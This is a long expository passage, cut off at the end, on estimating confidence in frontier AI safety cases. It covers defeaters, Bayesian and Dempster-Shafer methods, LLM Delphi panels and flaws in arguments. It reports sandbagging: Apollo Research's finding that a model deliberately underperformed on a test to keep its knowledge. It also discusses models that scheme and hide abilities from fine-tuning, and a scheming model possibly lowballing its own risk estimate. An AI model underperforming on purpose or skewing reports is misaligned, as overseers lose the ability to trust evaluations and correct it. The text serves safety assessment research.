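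Bloomfield and Rushby put the possibility of a shared flaw in a side-claim, but their calculation lowers confidence too much to account for it. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. They then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent, and get about 90%, which is less than the confidence from testing alone.

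This is lower than the 95% that testing gave by itself, so the extra evidence seems to have done harm. The calculation assumes that if the two methods are not diverse, they provide no support at all. But even if they overlap completely, the developer still has the 95% from testing, as the fifth row of the table implies. Allowing for this gives:

(0.9 × 0.995) + (0.1 × 0.95) = 0.99

The harsh version is appropriate if the suspected flaw would invalidate both lines, as with the model that hides its abilities. The milder version is better if the worry is only that the second line repeats the first.

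Barrett and colleagues describe a way to judge how much a second piece of evidence adds. It adds most when it would be surprising if the claim were false, even to somebody who had already seen the first piece. Suppose that one test has left a team 90% confident that a model is safe, and that a safe model would pass a second test 99% of the time. The value of the second test depends on how an unsafe model would do, given that it got through the first:

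- If the unsafe model would pass 95% of the time, a pass raises confidence from 90% to only 90.4%.
- If the unsafe model would pass 20% of the time, a pass raises confidence to 97.8%.

### Bayesian networks

When the parts of an argument depend on one another in complicated ways, a team can draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts with arrows showing which facts influence which. People estimate each fact's probability under every combination of the facts that influence it. Software then calculates how evidence about one fact changes the probabilities of the others.

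Bloomfield and Rushby give an example about software testing. A test can mislead if the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether the software gave the right answer, is wrong. The oracle and the software both come from the same specification, so an error in the specification can affect both. Using invented probabilities, they found that:

- correct software would pass the tests 98.5% of the time, but incorrect software would also pass 33% of the time
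- passing would raise confidence that the software is correct from 98.5% to 99.5%
- after a failed test, there would still be a 59% chance that the software is correct

The tests are therefore weak evidence, mainly because the oracle is unreliable. If the engineers first check that the specification is easy to test against, incorrect software passes only 13% of the time. Simply multiplying the probabilities would not have revealed that the oracle was the main problem. Developers who use one AI model to grade another's answers have a similar problem, since the grader is also an oracle.

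Bloomfield and Rushby say that their inputs were "plucked from the air". They think the relationships in a network matter more than the exact values, and recommend networks only for steps with complex dependencies. Software cannot generate a useful network from the safety case automatically, because the safety case does not record how the sub-claims depend on one another, and a person has to work that out.

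### Dempster-Shafer theory

Dempster-Shafer theory separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Suppose that a reviewer divides one unit of belief as follows:

- 0.6 to "the system is safe"
- 0.1 to "the system is unsafe"
- 0.3 to "it could be either"

The reviewer's belief that the system is safe is 0.6, and their belief that it is unsafe is 0.1. The "plausibility" that it is safe is one minus the belief that it is unsafe, or 0.9. If the reviewer had instead given a single probability of 0.6 that the system is safe, this would have implied a 0.4 probability that it is unsafe, even though 0.3 of that reflects ignorance.

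This distinction could be useful for frontier AI, where a developer often has little evidence either way. But the theory needs a rule for combining evidence from different sources, and researchers have proposed many competing ones. Bloomfield and Rushby take their number as a sign that nobody has settled the question. They think the theory is a plausible way to evaluate evidence but a poor fit for the logical steps above it.

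### Graydon and Holloway's tests

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined whether methods like these work in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They reviewed twelve techniques, of which five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. A journal published a version of the study in 2017.

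Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce the example published by each technique's inventors, then changed it to see whether the technique still gave a believable answer. They kept the inventors' rules and weights where they could, so that nobody could say they had misused the technique. For nine of the twelve techniques, they found a case where the answer was implausible. They had no suitable example for the other three, so Bloomfield and Rushby's later claim that all twelve failed is not quite right.

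One technique based on Dempster-Shafer theory gave a score of 0.80 to an argument that engineers had dealt with 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway then changed the evidence for one hazard from good to very bad. The score fell only to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument as acceptable, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed the bad evidence.

Merging 19 of the well-supported hazards into one lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.08 and made the argument unacceptable, although the system and the evidence about it had not changed. How finely to divide hazards is often an arbitrary choice, so it should not determine whether a system looks safe.

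A technique based on Bayesian networks had the opposite problem of barely responding to a large change in its inputs. Its inventors assumed 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete and calculated 89% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86%. Nobody with so little confidence in the list would be that confident in the system.

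Another technique relied on a questionnaire about the quality of a hazard log. One question was whether there was information about the competence of the people who wrote the log. Graydon and Holloway imagined a log written by two engineers with a long record of incompetence. That record counts as information, so the answer is yes, and the log gets a very high rating.

They also found little evidence for the techniques. The inventors of one had run an experiment with 31 master's students, and the inventors of another had surveyed 21 safety experts after giving them a presentation. The other ten techniques had no such evidence. Few of the papers explained how to use the result to make a decision, so a reader could not tell whether 80% confidence was enough.

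A worked example with a sensible answer shows only that a technique can give a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway suggested some harder tests:

- Do different people who apply the technique to the same argument get similar results?
- Do different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar results?
- Do systems with higher scores have fewer accidents?

Many practitioners are sceptical of numerical methods too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could provide useful estimates for them.

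### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that most of these failures come from using probabilities to judge whether an argument is sound. In Assurance 2.0, a team first checks the logic and deals with the defeaters, and calculates confidence only if the argument passes. The team would therefore never calculate confidence for an argument with very bad evidence about one of its hazards.

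They also recalculated the example about the list of hazards. Their method multiplies by the confidence that the list is complete, so the result rises with that confidence, as it should. Confidence in safety is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 89.9% when it is 99.9%.

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer about dividing hazards is less convincing. Suppose an argument has two equally weighted sub-claims, with confidences of 95% and 50%, for an average of 72.5%. If the team splits the stronger sub-claim into ten, each with 95% confidence and the same weight as the weaker one, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because a well-designed argument divides naturally and smaller pieces of evidence would each deserve less confidence.

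A simpler solution is to split the weight of the original sub-claim evenly among the ten pieces that replaced it. Each piece then has a weight of 5%, and the average stays at 72.5%. The weights have to represent shares of the risk, though, so a team that gives every box in its diagram the same weight will still have the problem.

Checking the logic first also helps less when the evidence is only mediocre. Suppose an argument has twenty sub-claims of equal weight, nineteen with 95% confidence and one with 70%. A reviewer might well accept all twenty as true. The average confidence is 94%, and nobody could tell from that figure that one sub-claim is much weaker than the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the product and the sum of doubts as extra checks, because a single weak sub-claim strongly affects both.

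Their reply shows that the method handles Graydon and Holloway's particular examples better than the older techniques did. It includes none of the harder tests, so there is still no evidence that different teams would get similar figures or that higher figures are associated with fewer accidents.

### Counting doubts instead of weighing them

In eliminative argumentation, a team can avoid probabilities by reporting how many of the defeaters on its list it has eliminated. Goodenough and colleagues call this a Baconian measure, after Francis Bacon. A software tool described in fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* displays such a count on every claim. For example, a label of 15/29 means the team has eliminated 15 of 29 defeaters.

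A count is easy to check, but it treats all defeaters alike. Suppose that a team has listed 51 defeaters. Fifty have a 0.1% chance of being true, one has a 20% chance, and any of them would make the top claim false. The doubts add up to 25%:

(50 × 0.1%) + 20% = 25%

| What the team eliminates | Count | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 out of 51 | 25% |
| The fifty small defeaters | 50 out of 51 | 20% |
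| The one large defeater | 1 out of 51 | 5% |

A team that eliminates the fifty small defeaters has a nearly perfect count, but four fifths of the doubt remains. Eliminating only the large one does far more for safety, even though it adds only one to the count.

People who prefer counting can reply that nobody can justify the 0.1%. If each small defeater had a 1% chance of being true instead, the fifty would add up to 50%, and eliminating them would remove most of the doubt. Few people could say whether an unfamiliar failure of an AI model has a 0.1% or a 1% chance, so the weighted answer may rest on a guess. Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for the numbers the techniques need, and warned that precise figures can make people trust an assessment too much.

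Bloomfield and Rushby mention examples of problems with both numerical and verbal estimates. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials had described its prospects as a "fair chance", which people understood in different ways.

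The reply is a good argument against reporting 20.0% or 25.0% as though someone had measured it, but a weaker one for treating all defeaters alike. A team often knows that one doubt is much more serious than the rest, even if it cannot say by how much. It can describe the most serious open defeaters alongside the count. For example, "50 out of 51 are resolved, and the one left is that attacks may go unnoticed for weeks" is much more informative than 98% or 80%.

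### What the numbers are good for

Bloomfield and Rushby would base approval of a system on whether the argument is sound and has survived a serious search for defeaters, not on whether its confidence figure is high enough. They use the figures for more limited purposes, such as comparing two versions of an argument, finding its weak parts, and deciding where a less critical system can use cheaper evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise use them to balance effort across a case, not to judge it.

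The seven-day claim shows how this could work. The 17% means little by itself, because the inputs are invented. But the developer can ask how much it would gain by making each sub-claim certain:

| Sub-claim made certain | Confidence in the seven-day claim |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Revision | 22% |
| Shutdown | 31% |
| Detection | 36% |

Based on these figures, further work on the revision protocol would be a poor use of time, even if every estimate were somewhat too low. The ranking of detection and shutdown is less certain, because a modest change to either estimate could reverse it. The developer could try other values to see which conclusions still hold.

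Bloomfield and Rushby defend such comparisons by arguing that the method's pessimism affects all the figures in the same way. This is reasonable when a team compares two versions of the same argument at the same level of detail. It is much less reasonable when a board compares a case that lists 40 doubts with one that lists 400, since the longer case may score lower only because its authors looked harder for doubts.

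## Where do the probabilities come from, and how far can they be trusted?

Most of the probabilities in the seven-day argument are invented, and the 19% chance of scheming came from a panel of language models. A team that wants better figures can draw on past frequencies, test results, expert judgement or forecasts from a model, depending on which are useful for the defeater in question.

| Source | Suits doubts about | Example |
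|---|---|---|
| Past frequencies | Failures that have happened many times in similar conditions | How often do companies take more than a day to notice an attack? |
| Test results | Failures that the team can provoke on purpose | Does the shutdown protocol work? |
| Expert judgement | People, organisations and the near future | Would executives really switch off a profitable model? |
| Forecasts from a model | Harm that takes several steps, each of which somebody can estimate | How much would an AI system add to losses from ransomware? |

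Past frequencies look like the most solid of these sources, but the records have gaps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who worried that developers publicise successes more readily than failures, and that databases of software vulnerabilities rarely record whether AI played a part in an attack.

Missing cases can also mislead a team. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that American analysts in the Second World War counted bullet holes in aircraft returning from combat, and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. This seemed to favour armouring the fuselage, but the engines needed the armour because planes hit there had mostly not come back. Records of cyberattacks likewise contain only the attacks that somebody eventually noticed, so they understate the average detection time.

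Tests avoid this problem, but there are often too few of them. A shutdown protocol that fails 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding in ten rehearsals in a row. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence would take about 300 successful rehearsals in a row. Benchmarks can show that a model has a capability, but they provide little evidence of how often people would misuse it or how much harm they would do.

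Expert judgement is sometimes the only source for a probability, particularly when the doubt is about how a company will behave under pressure. A forecast from a model, whether a set of equations or a chatbot, depends on the frequencies, tests and judgements that went into it.

### How much does a piece of evidence prove?

Evidence supports a claim if it would be more expected with the claim true than with the claim false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more:

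likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence makes no difference. To update a probability, first turn it into odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 95% is odds of 19. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a safety case claims that a model is too weak to help devise new cyberattacks, and the evidence is that it failed a test of that ability. A capable model might also fail if the testers wrote poor prompts or gave it the wrong tools. To use illustrative figures, if a weak model would fail 98% of the time and a capable one 20%, the likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.20 = 4.9. If the testers were careless and a capable model would fail 70% of the time, the ratio is only 1.4.

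| Confidence before the test | A capable model would fail | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% of the time | 4.9 | 83% |
| 50% | 70% of the time | 1.4 | 58% |
| 95% | 70% of the time | 1.4 | 96% |

The last row has the highest final confidence and one of the two weak tests. A developer who was already 95% sure can run a careless test and truthfully report 96% confidence "given the test results", even though the test added only about one percentage point. Reviewers should therefore ask how confident the developer was before the test as well as after it.

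Philosophers have proposed several "confirmation measures" to separate the contribution of the evidence from what people believed already. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss three that are easy to calculate:

- **Eells:** confidence after minus confidence before
- **Keynes:** the logarithm of confidence after divided by confidence before
- **Good:** the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which comes from wartime codebreaking by Good and Alan Turing

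Eells' and Good's measures can disagree. The careful test raises confidence by 33 points for somebody who starts at 50%, but by only 4 points for somebody who starts at 95%. The careless test raises it by 8 points from a start of 50%, so Eells' measure scores that test higher than the careful test from a start of 95%. Good's measure gives the careful test the same score from either start, and always a higher score than the careless test, which makes it the better guide to the quality of a test.

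Bloomfield and Rushby advise against using any of these numbers as a rigid criterion. They value the questions behind the numbers, especially how likely a result would be if the claim were false, which people have to consider when they use Good's measure. For a capability test, a developer can partly answer that question by giving the same test to models already known to be capable and counting how many fail.

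They also recommend judging evidence by how well it supports the useful claim, that the model is weak in the hands of real attackers, rather than the measured claim, that it scored below a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks.

The opposite mistake is to treat strong evidence as proof. In a standard example, a medical test detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people, and 1% of the population has the disease. The likelihood ratio is 10, yet a person who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill. People asked to estimate this chance gave an average answer of 85%. An alarm for a rare kind of model misbehaviour could mislead a safety team in the same way. If the same figures applied, the alarm would raise the probability of misbehaviour from 1% to about 9%, which the team should take seriously even though the alarm would probably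 be false.

### Fifty copies of one expert

Barrett and colleagues wanted estimates that another team could reproduce. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. All 50 of their experts were instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They played 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and regulatory policy analyst.

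The panel had up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed least between rounds.

Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All were posted after the model's training data ended in October 2023 and had known answers by the time of the study. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the Metaculus crowd's and better calibrated, meaning closer to how often the events happened. The crowd's forecasts dated from just before each question closed, so the crowd sometimes had more than six months of extra news to use.

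This result is encouraging, but 100 questions is a small sample, and a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. If 35 of the 100 answers were "yes", a forecaster who said 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which events to worry about.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about the eight defeaters that Goemans and colleagues had listed for their cyber safety case. The table gives the average and standard deviation across ten runs.

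| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4% |
| Cyber risks outpace the monitoring | 71% ± 6% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% ± 5% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% ± 6% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% ± 4% |
| The developer cannot see how others enhance the model | 62% ± 7% |
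| The model schemes and bypasses fine-tuning | 19% ± 5% |

The first seven estimates differ so little, compared with the variation between runs, that they give little indication of which of the seven possibilities is most likely. In effect, the panel distinguished only between scheming and everything else.

The small standard deviations show that the procedure is repeatable, but fifty instances of one model can repeat the same mistake. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) examined this problem with newer models. Estimates from one model given different expert personas differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by only 0.5 after the personas saw a summary of the group's views. Estimates from different models given the same persona differed by an average of 4.8 points at first and still by 4.4 afterwards. Agreement among personas is therefore weak evidence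 that they are right, and a panel should include several models.

The defeaters also have no set way to decide whether they are true. A Metaculus question has a closing date and rules for deciding the answer, but "developers have incentives not to shut a model down" has neither. The incentive surely exists, but whether it would delay a shutdown by more than a day is a separate question with a different probability, and it is unclear which question the panel answered.

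### Is 19% still a reasonable figure for scheming?

The panel's model had no training data from after October 2023, so it could not have learned about most of the experiments on scheming. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024), the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that several models schemed in staged tests. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge, and deliberately did worse on the arithmetic.

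That result is directly relevant to capability tests because it shows a model failing one on purpose. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, since the researchers designed the situation to tempt the model. The panel's defeater was also narrower, because it requires the model to keep hiding its abilities when developers fine-tune it to bring them out. The later evidence is a reason to raise the estimate above 19%, but it doesn't provide a new figure, and no one appears to have asked a newer panel the same question.

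A team can still work out how much the figure matters. Take the careful test above, and assume that a capable model that schemes would always fail on purpose. Starting from 50% confidence that the model is weak:

| Chance that a capable model schemes | Likelihood ratio of a failed test | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9 | 83% |
| 5% | 4.1 | 80% |
| 19% | 2.8 | 74% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 62% |

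The difference between a 19% and a 25% chance is not worth arguing over, since the higher figure lowers the final confidence by only about three points. But at 50%, the test would lose most of its value, and the developer would need evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation.

### How much do human experts disagree?

The most detailed attempt to get such numbers from people comes from a project led by SaferAI, an AI safety organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they do.

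For one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. For each estimate, the experts gave the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Asking the questions in this order is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and made a second set of estimates.

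The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't go above 100%. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, which suggests the expert overlooked that baseline.

Murray and colleagues had no real outcomes to compare with the estimates, so they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people should if they notice that their peers disagree. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This measures whether experts recognise that they are outliers, but all nine could still be far from the truth, as Murray and colleagues point out.

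A different panel can give a considerably different answer. In an earlier study of AI-assisted malware, also led by Murray, two human panels answered the same questions. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points.

A larger panel reduces the statistical error but doesn't remove this problem. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. Of the figures published for the five most severe risks, the highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

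That interval concerns the average opinion of experts like these. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true risk lies inside it, and Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise belief, not "calibrated real-world frequencies". Their definition of catastrophe covered both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, so two experts who gave the same figure may have had different events in mind. Averages can also hide extreme disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

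### Are newer language models any better at this?

Lorenz and Fritz tested newer models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a simulated panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the other agents' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

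The panels did much worse when the researchers removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, and restoring the agents' names recovered most of the loss. The models seem to have relied on prior information about those agents. Using such information is legitimate, but a safety case is usually about a new system, for which less of it is available.

The simulated experts' stated uncertainty was less reliable than their best guesses. The ranges they called plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A team that used those ranges as limits on risk would often be wrong.

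In the ransomware study, simulated experts running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave probability estimates within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones. They also sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less than a weaker one, which makes no sense when the stronger system can do everything the weaker one can.

Some apparent disagreements are misunderstandings. According to the briefing for the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz asked simulated panels about the size of a payment, four of the five experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. They found the mistake by reading the experts' written explanations, which is a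 good argument for requiring them from any panel, human or simulated.

Predicting benchmark scores is very different from predicting a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the models making the estimates are built the same way as the models being assessed. This matters most when estimating the probability of scheming, since a scheming model might have a motive to give a low figure.

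They suggest testing parts of a forecast when the whole cannot be tested. For example, researchers can give novice hackers an AI model, measure how much better they do, and compare the improvement with the experts' predictions. This trial could correct one input to a ransomware forecast, but it would not show how many criminals will use the model.

### What does "unlikely" mean?

A team may therefore prefer to call a defeater "unlikely" without giving a number, but readers will then supply their own. In an experiment that Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, people took "unlikely" to mean 24% on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points, so one reader may think of 10% and another of 40%.

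Experts also disagree about what "likely" means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50% or less. One of them took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. The example card rated the doubt about late detection "likely", and its readers could disagree just as widely.

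People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a more severe outcome, even if a milder outcome is equally common, according to the studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). So even if a safety team rates plausibility and severity in separate columns, the severity rating may raise readers' estimates of plausibility.

Two phrases that convey similar probabilities can also have different effects. Juanchich and colleagues compared "it is unlikely" with "there is a small possibility", which people put at 24% and 19%. When asked to complete a sentence, 97% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who saw "a small possibility". People were also more likely to think that a scientist disagreed with colleagues if the scientist said "unlikely" (48%) rather than "a small possibility" (22%). "It is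 unlikely that the model is hiding its abilities" could therefore reassure a board more than "there is a small possibility that the model is hiding its abilities", although the first phrase conveys a slightly higher probability.

Language models interpret some probability phrases differently from people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 11 probability phrases to 19 models. The models put the phrases in the same order as people, but most gave "unlikely" a higher number than people did. The widest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. If one model drafts a safety case and another summarises it for the board, the meaning of "possible" may change without anyone noticing.

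An agreed scale for phrases such as "very unlikely" only partly prevents misunderstanding. Climate scientists use that phrase for anything below 10%, while American intelligence analysts use it for 5% to 20%. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that giving people the table of definitions made their interpretations only slightly more consistent. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of presenting the definitions to 924 people. Understanding improved substantially only when the range appeared in brackets beside the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

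### Are rough numbers better than words?

Murray and colleagues argue for publishing even very uncertain numbers, because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. Two reviewers who both call a doubt "unlikely" may not discover that one means 5% and the other 35%. A team can also add up numbers, compare them with a threshold and, for events that happen often enough, later check whether the numbers were right.

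When people pass a probability estimate up an organisation, its caveats can get lost. Graydon and Holloway's warning that people tend to trust precise figures too much applies here, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their own exact results for now. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop feared that very detailed models give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

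But using words instead of numbers does not remove the uncertainty. If both malware panels had written "fairly likely", they would have disagreed just as much, and the disagreement would have been harder to notice. It seems better to give a phrase with a rough range and the source of the estimate than to give a word or a single figure alone. An example would be "There is a small possibility (5–30%) that managers would delay a shutdown, in the judgement of six staff who took part in the rehearsal."

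The team can then try both ends of the range. If it would make the same decision at 5% and at 30%, the estimate is good enough. If not, the team knows which estimate needs more evidence. Jackson and colleagues add that two risk models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same safeguard as the most helpful.

For some doubts, an honest estimate of the probability might range from one in ten million to one in a hundred. Such a range is hardly more informative than "nobody knows", and its midpoint would be misleading. The borehole approach of assuming that the failure happens works better for these doubts.

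## How should a safety case allow for failures nobody has thought of?

A team can estimate the probability of a failure only after somebody has thought of it. Suppose a safety case lists twelve ways a model could cause serious harm, and the team has accurate probability estimates for all twelve. The team still can't use those estimates to tell whether there is a thirteenth way, or how likely it is.

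The argument covers a hazard nobody has listed only through the side-claim that the list is complete. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a system with two hazards, the argument has a part for each hazard and another for "everything else". They put 99% confidence in the side-claim that these parts cover all the cases, which lowers confidence in this step of the argument from 90.5% to 89.6%. Engineers can test how the system copes with either hazard but not with "everything else", so the 99% has to come from the quality of the hazard analysis.

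Bloomfield and Rushby admit that an argument over a list of a system's hazards shows only that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe", which is weaker than showing that the system is safe in all circumstances. A team that searches carelessly for hazards can make this weaker claim more easily than a careful team, because it is likely to find fewer of them.

Some gaps in a safety case are easy to close. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's phrase "unknown knowns" for assumptions so familiar that nobody states them. The developers in the seven-day example might never write down that the model runs only on their own servers, because they all know it. An outsider could find that gap in an afternoon, but extra reviewers may not help with a kind of attack that nobody anywhere has imagined.

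### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for a flaw without knowing what it is. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, they are really giving its chance if their argument is right. The full probability is:

P(harm) = P(harm, if the argument is right) × P(argument is right) + P(harm, if the argument is wrong) × P(argument is wrong)

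Suppose a developer claims that the risk of a disaster is one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. Then:

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

The risk is about one in 10,000, or a hundred times the developer's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The developer could try to reduce the total in several ways:

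| Improvement | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 9,900 |
| Cut the claimed risk from one in a million to one in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cut the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| Cut the chance of disaster, if there is a flaw, from 1% to 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 |

When unforeseen failures are much more likely than the ones the developer already knows about, further work on the known risks would achieve almost nothing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. A figure of 10⁻²⁰ would have been just as reassuring, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics is far larger than either number.

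Correcting for possible flaws in the argument matters less when the claimed risk is high, unless the argument is also shaky. For example, if a developer claims a 1% risk, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and a 10% chance of harm if it is, the total risk is 2.8%. The correction matters much more for a threshold as low as Buhl and colleagues' one in ten million per year. With even a 1% chance of a flaw, the developer would have to show that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was below one in 100,000 if the argument was wrong, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that.

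### How often are careful arguments wrong?

Somebody still has to estimate the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues look at error rates in other work where people try hard to be right:

- Biomedical journals retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.
- Hospital staff got the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time when giving drugs.
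- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

The highest of these rates is more than a thousand times the lowest, partly because they count different things. Some include rounding errors, which rarely change a conclusion, while retraction rates miss many seriously flawed papers. Ord and colleagues conclude that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is rather optimistic for a typical scientific argument.

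How likely a safety case is to be flawed depends on what counts as a flaw. The developers of two industrial safety cases accepted about 43 of GPT-4's criticisms, so the chance that a safety case contains some mistake must be close to 100%. But the formula uses the chance of a mistake serious enough that the claimed risk no longer follows, and nobody has measured that.

Ord and colleagues suggest splitting the question by asking whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model of the particular situation is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. They give an example of each kind of failure:

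- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was also heating it.
- **Model:** the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

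In an AI safety case, a mistake in the script that scores a test is a calculation error, and a test that does not resemble real attacks is a model error. The underlying theory is probably weaker than either the calculations or the models. Physicists can rely on laws that others have checked for a century, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how an AI system that behaves well in one situation will behave in another. A flaw rate taken from physics or medicine therefore probably underestimates how often AI safety cases are flawed.

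The chance of harm if the argument is wrong is even harder to estimate. The safety report for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State, shows why it should be considered separately. Part of the report put the risk of creating a substance that would consume the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

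Ord and colleagues use this as evidence that expert safety arguments contain flaws. But a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

### Is the correction too powerful?

Allowing for mistakes nearly always raises a very low risk estimate. If a developer claims a risk of one in a billion, the true figure could be far higher but only slightly lower, because risk can't fall below zero. This doesn't apply to a claim of 50%, where a mistake could have made the estimate either too high or too low.

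This reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues argue that nobody has a plausible account of how it would, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out. This argument works for the pencil, but a developer can't use it for a model that may be able to help with cyberattacks, because people can already describe how releasing the model might cause harm.

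Their own argument might be wrong too. They consider a 90% chance that it is, and that people should take safety reports at face value. A reader who would otherwise have raised a one-in-a-billion estimate to one in a million should then still raise it to about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure:

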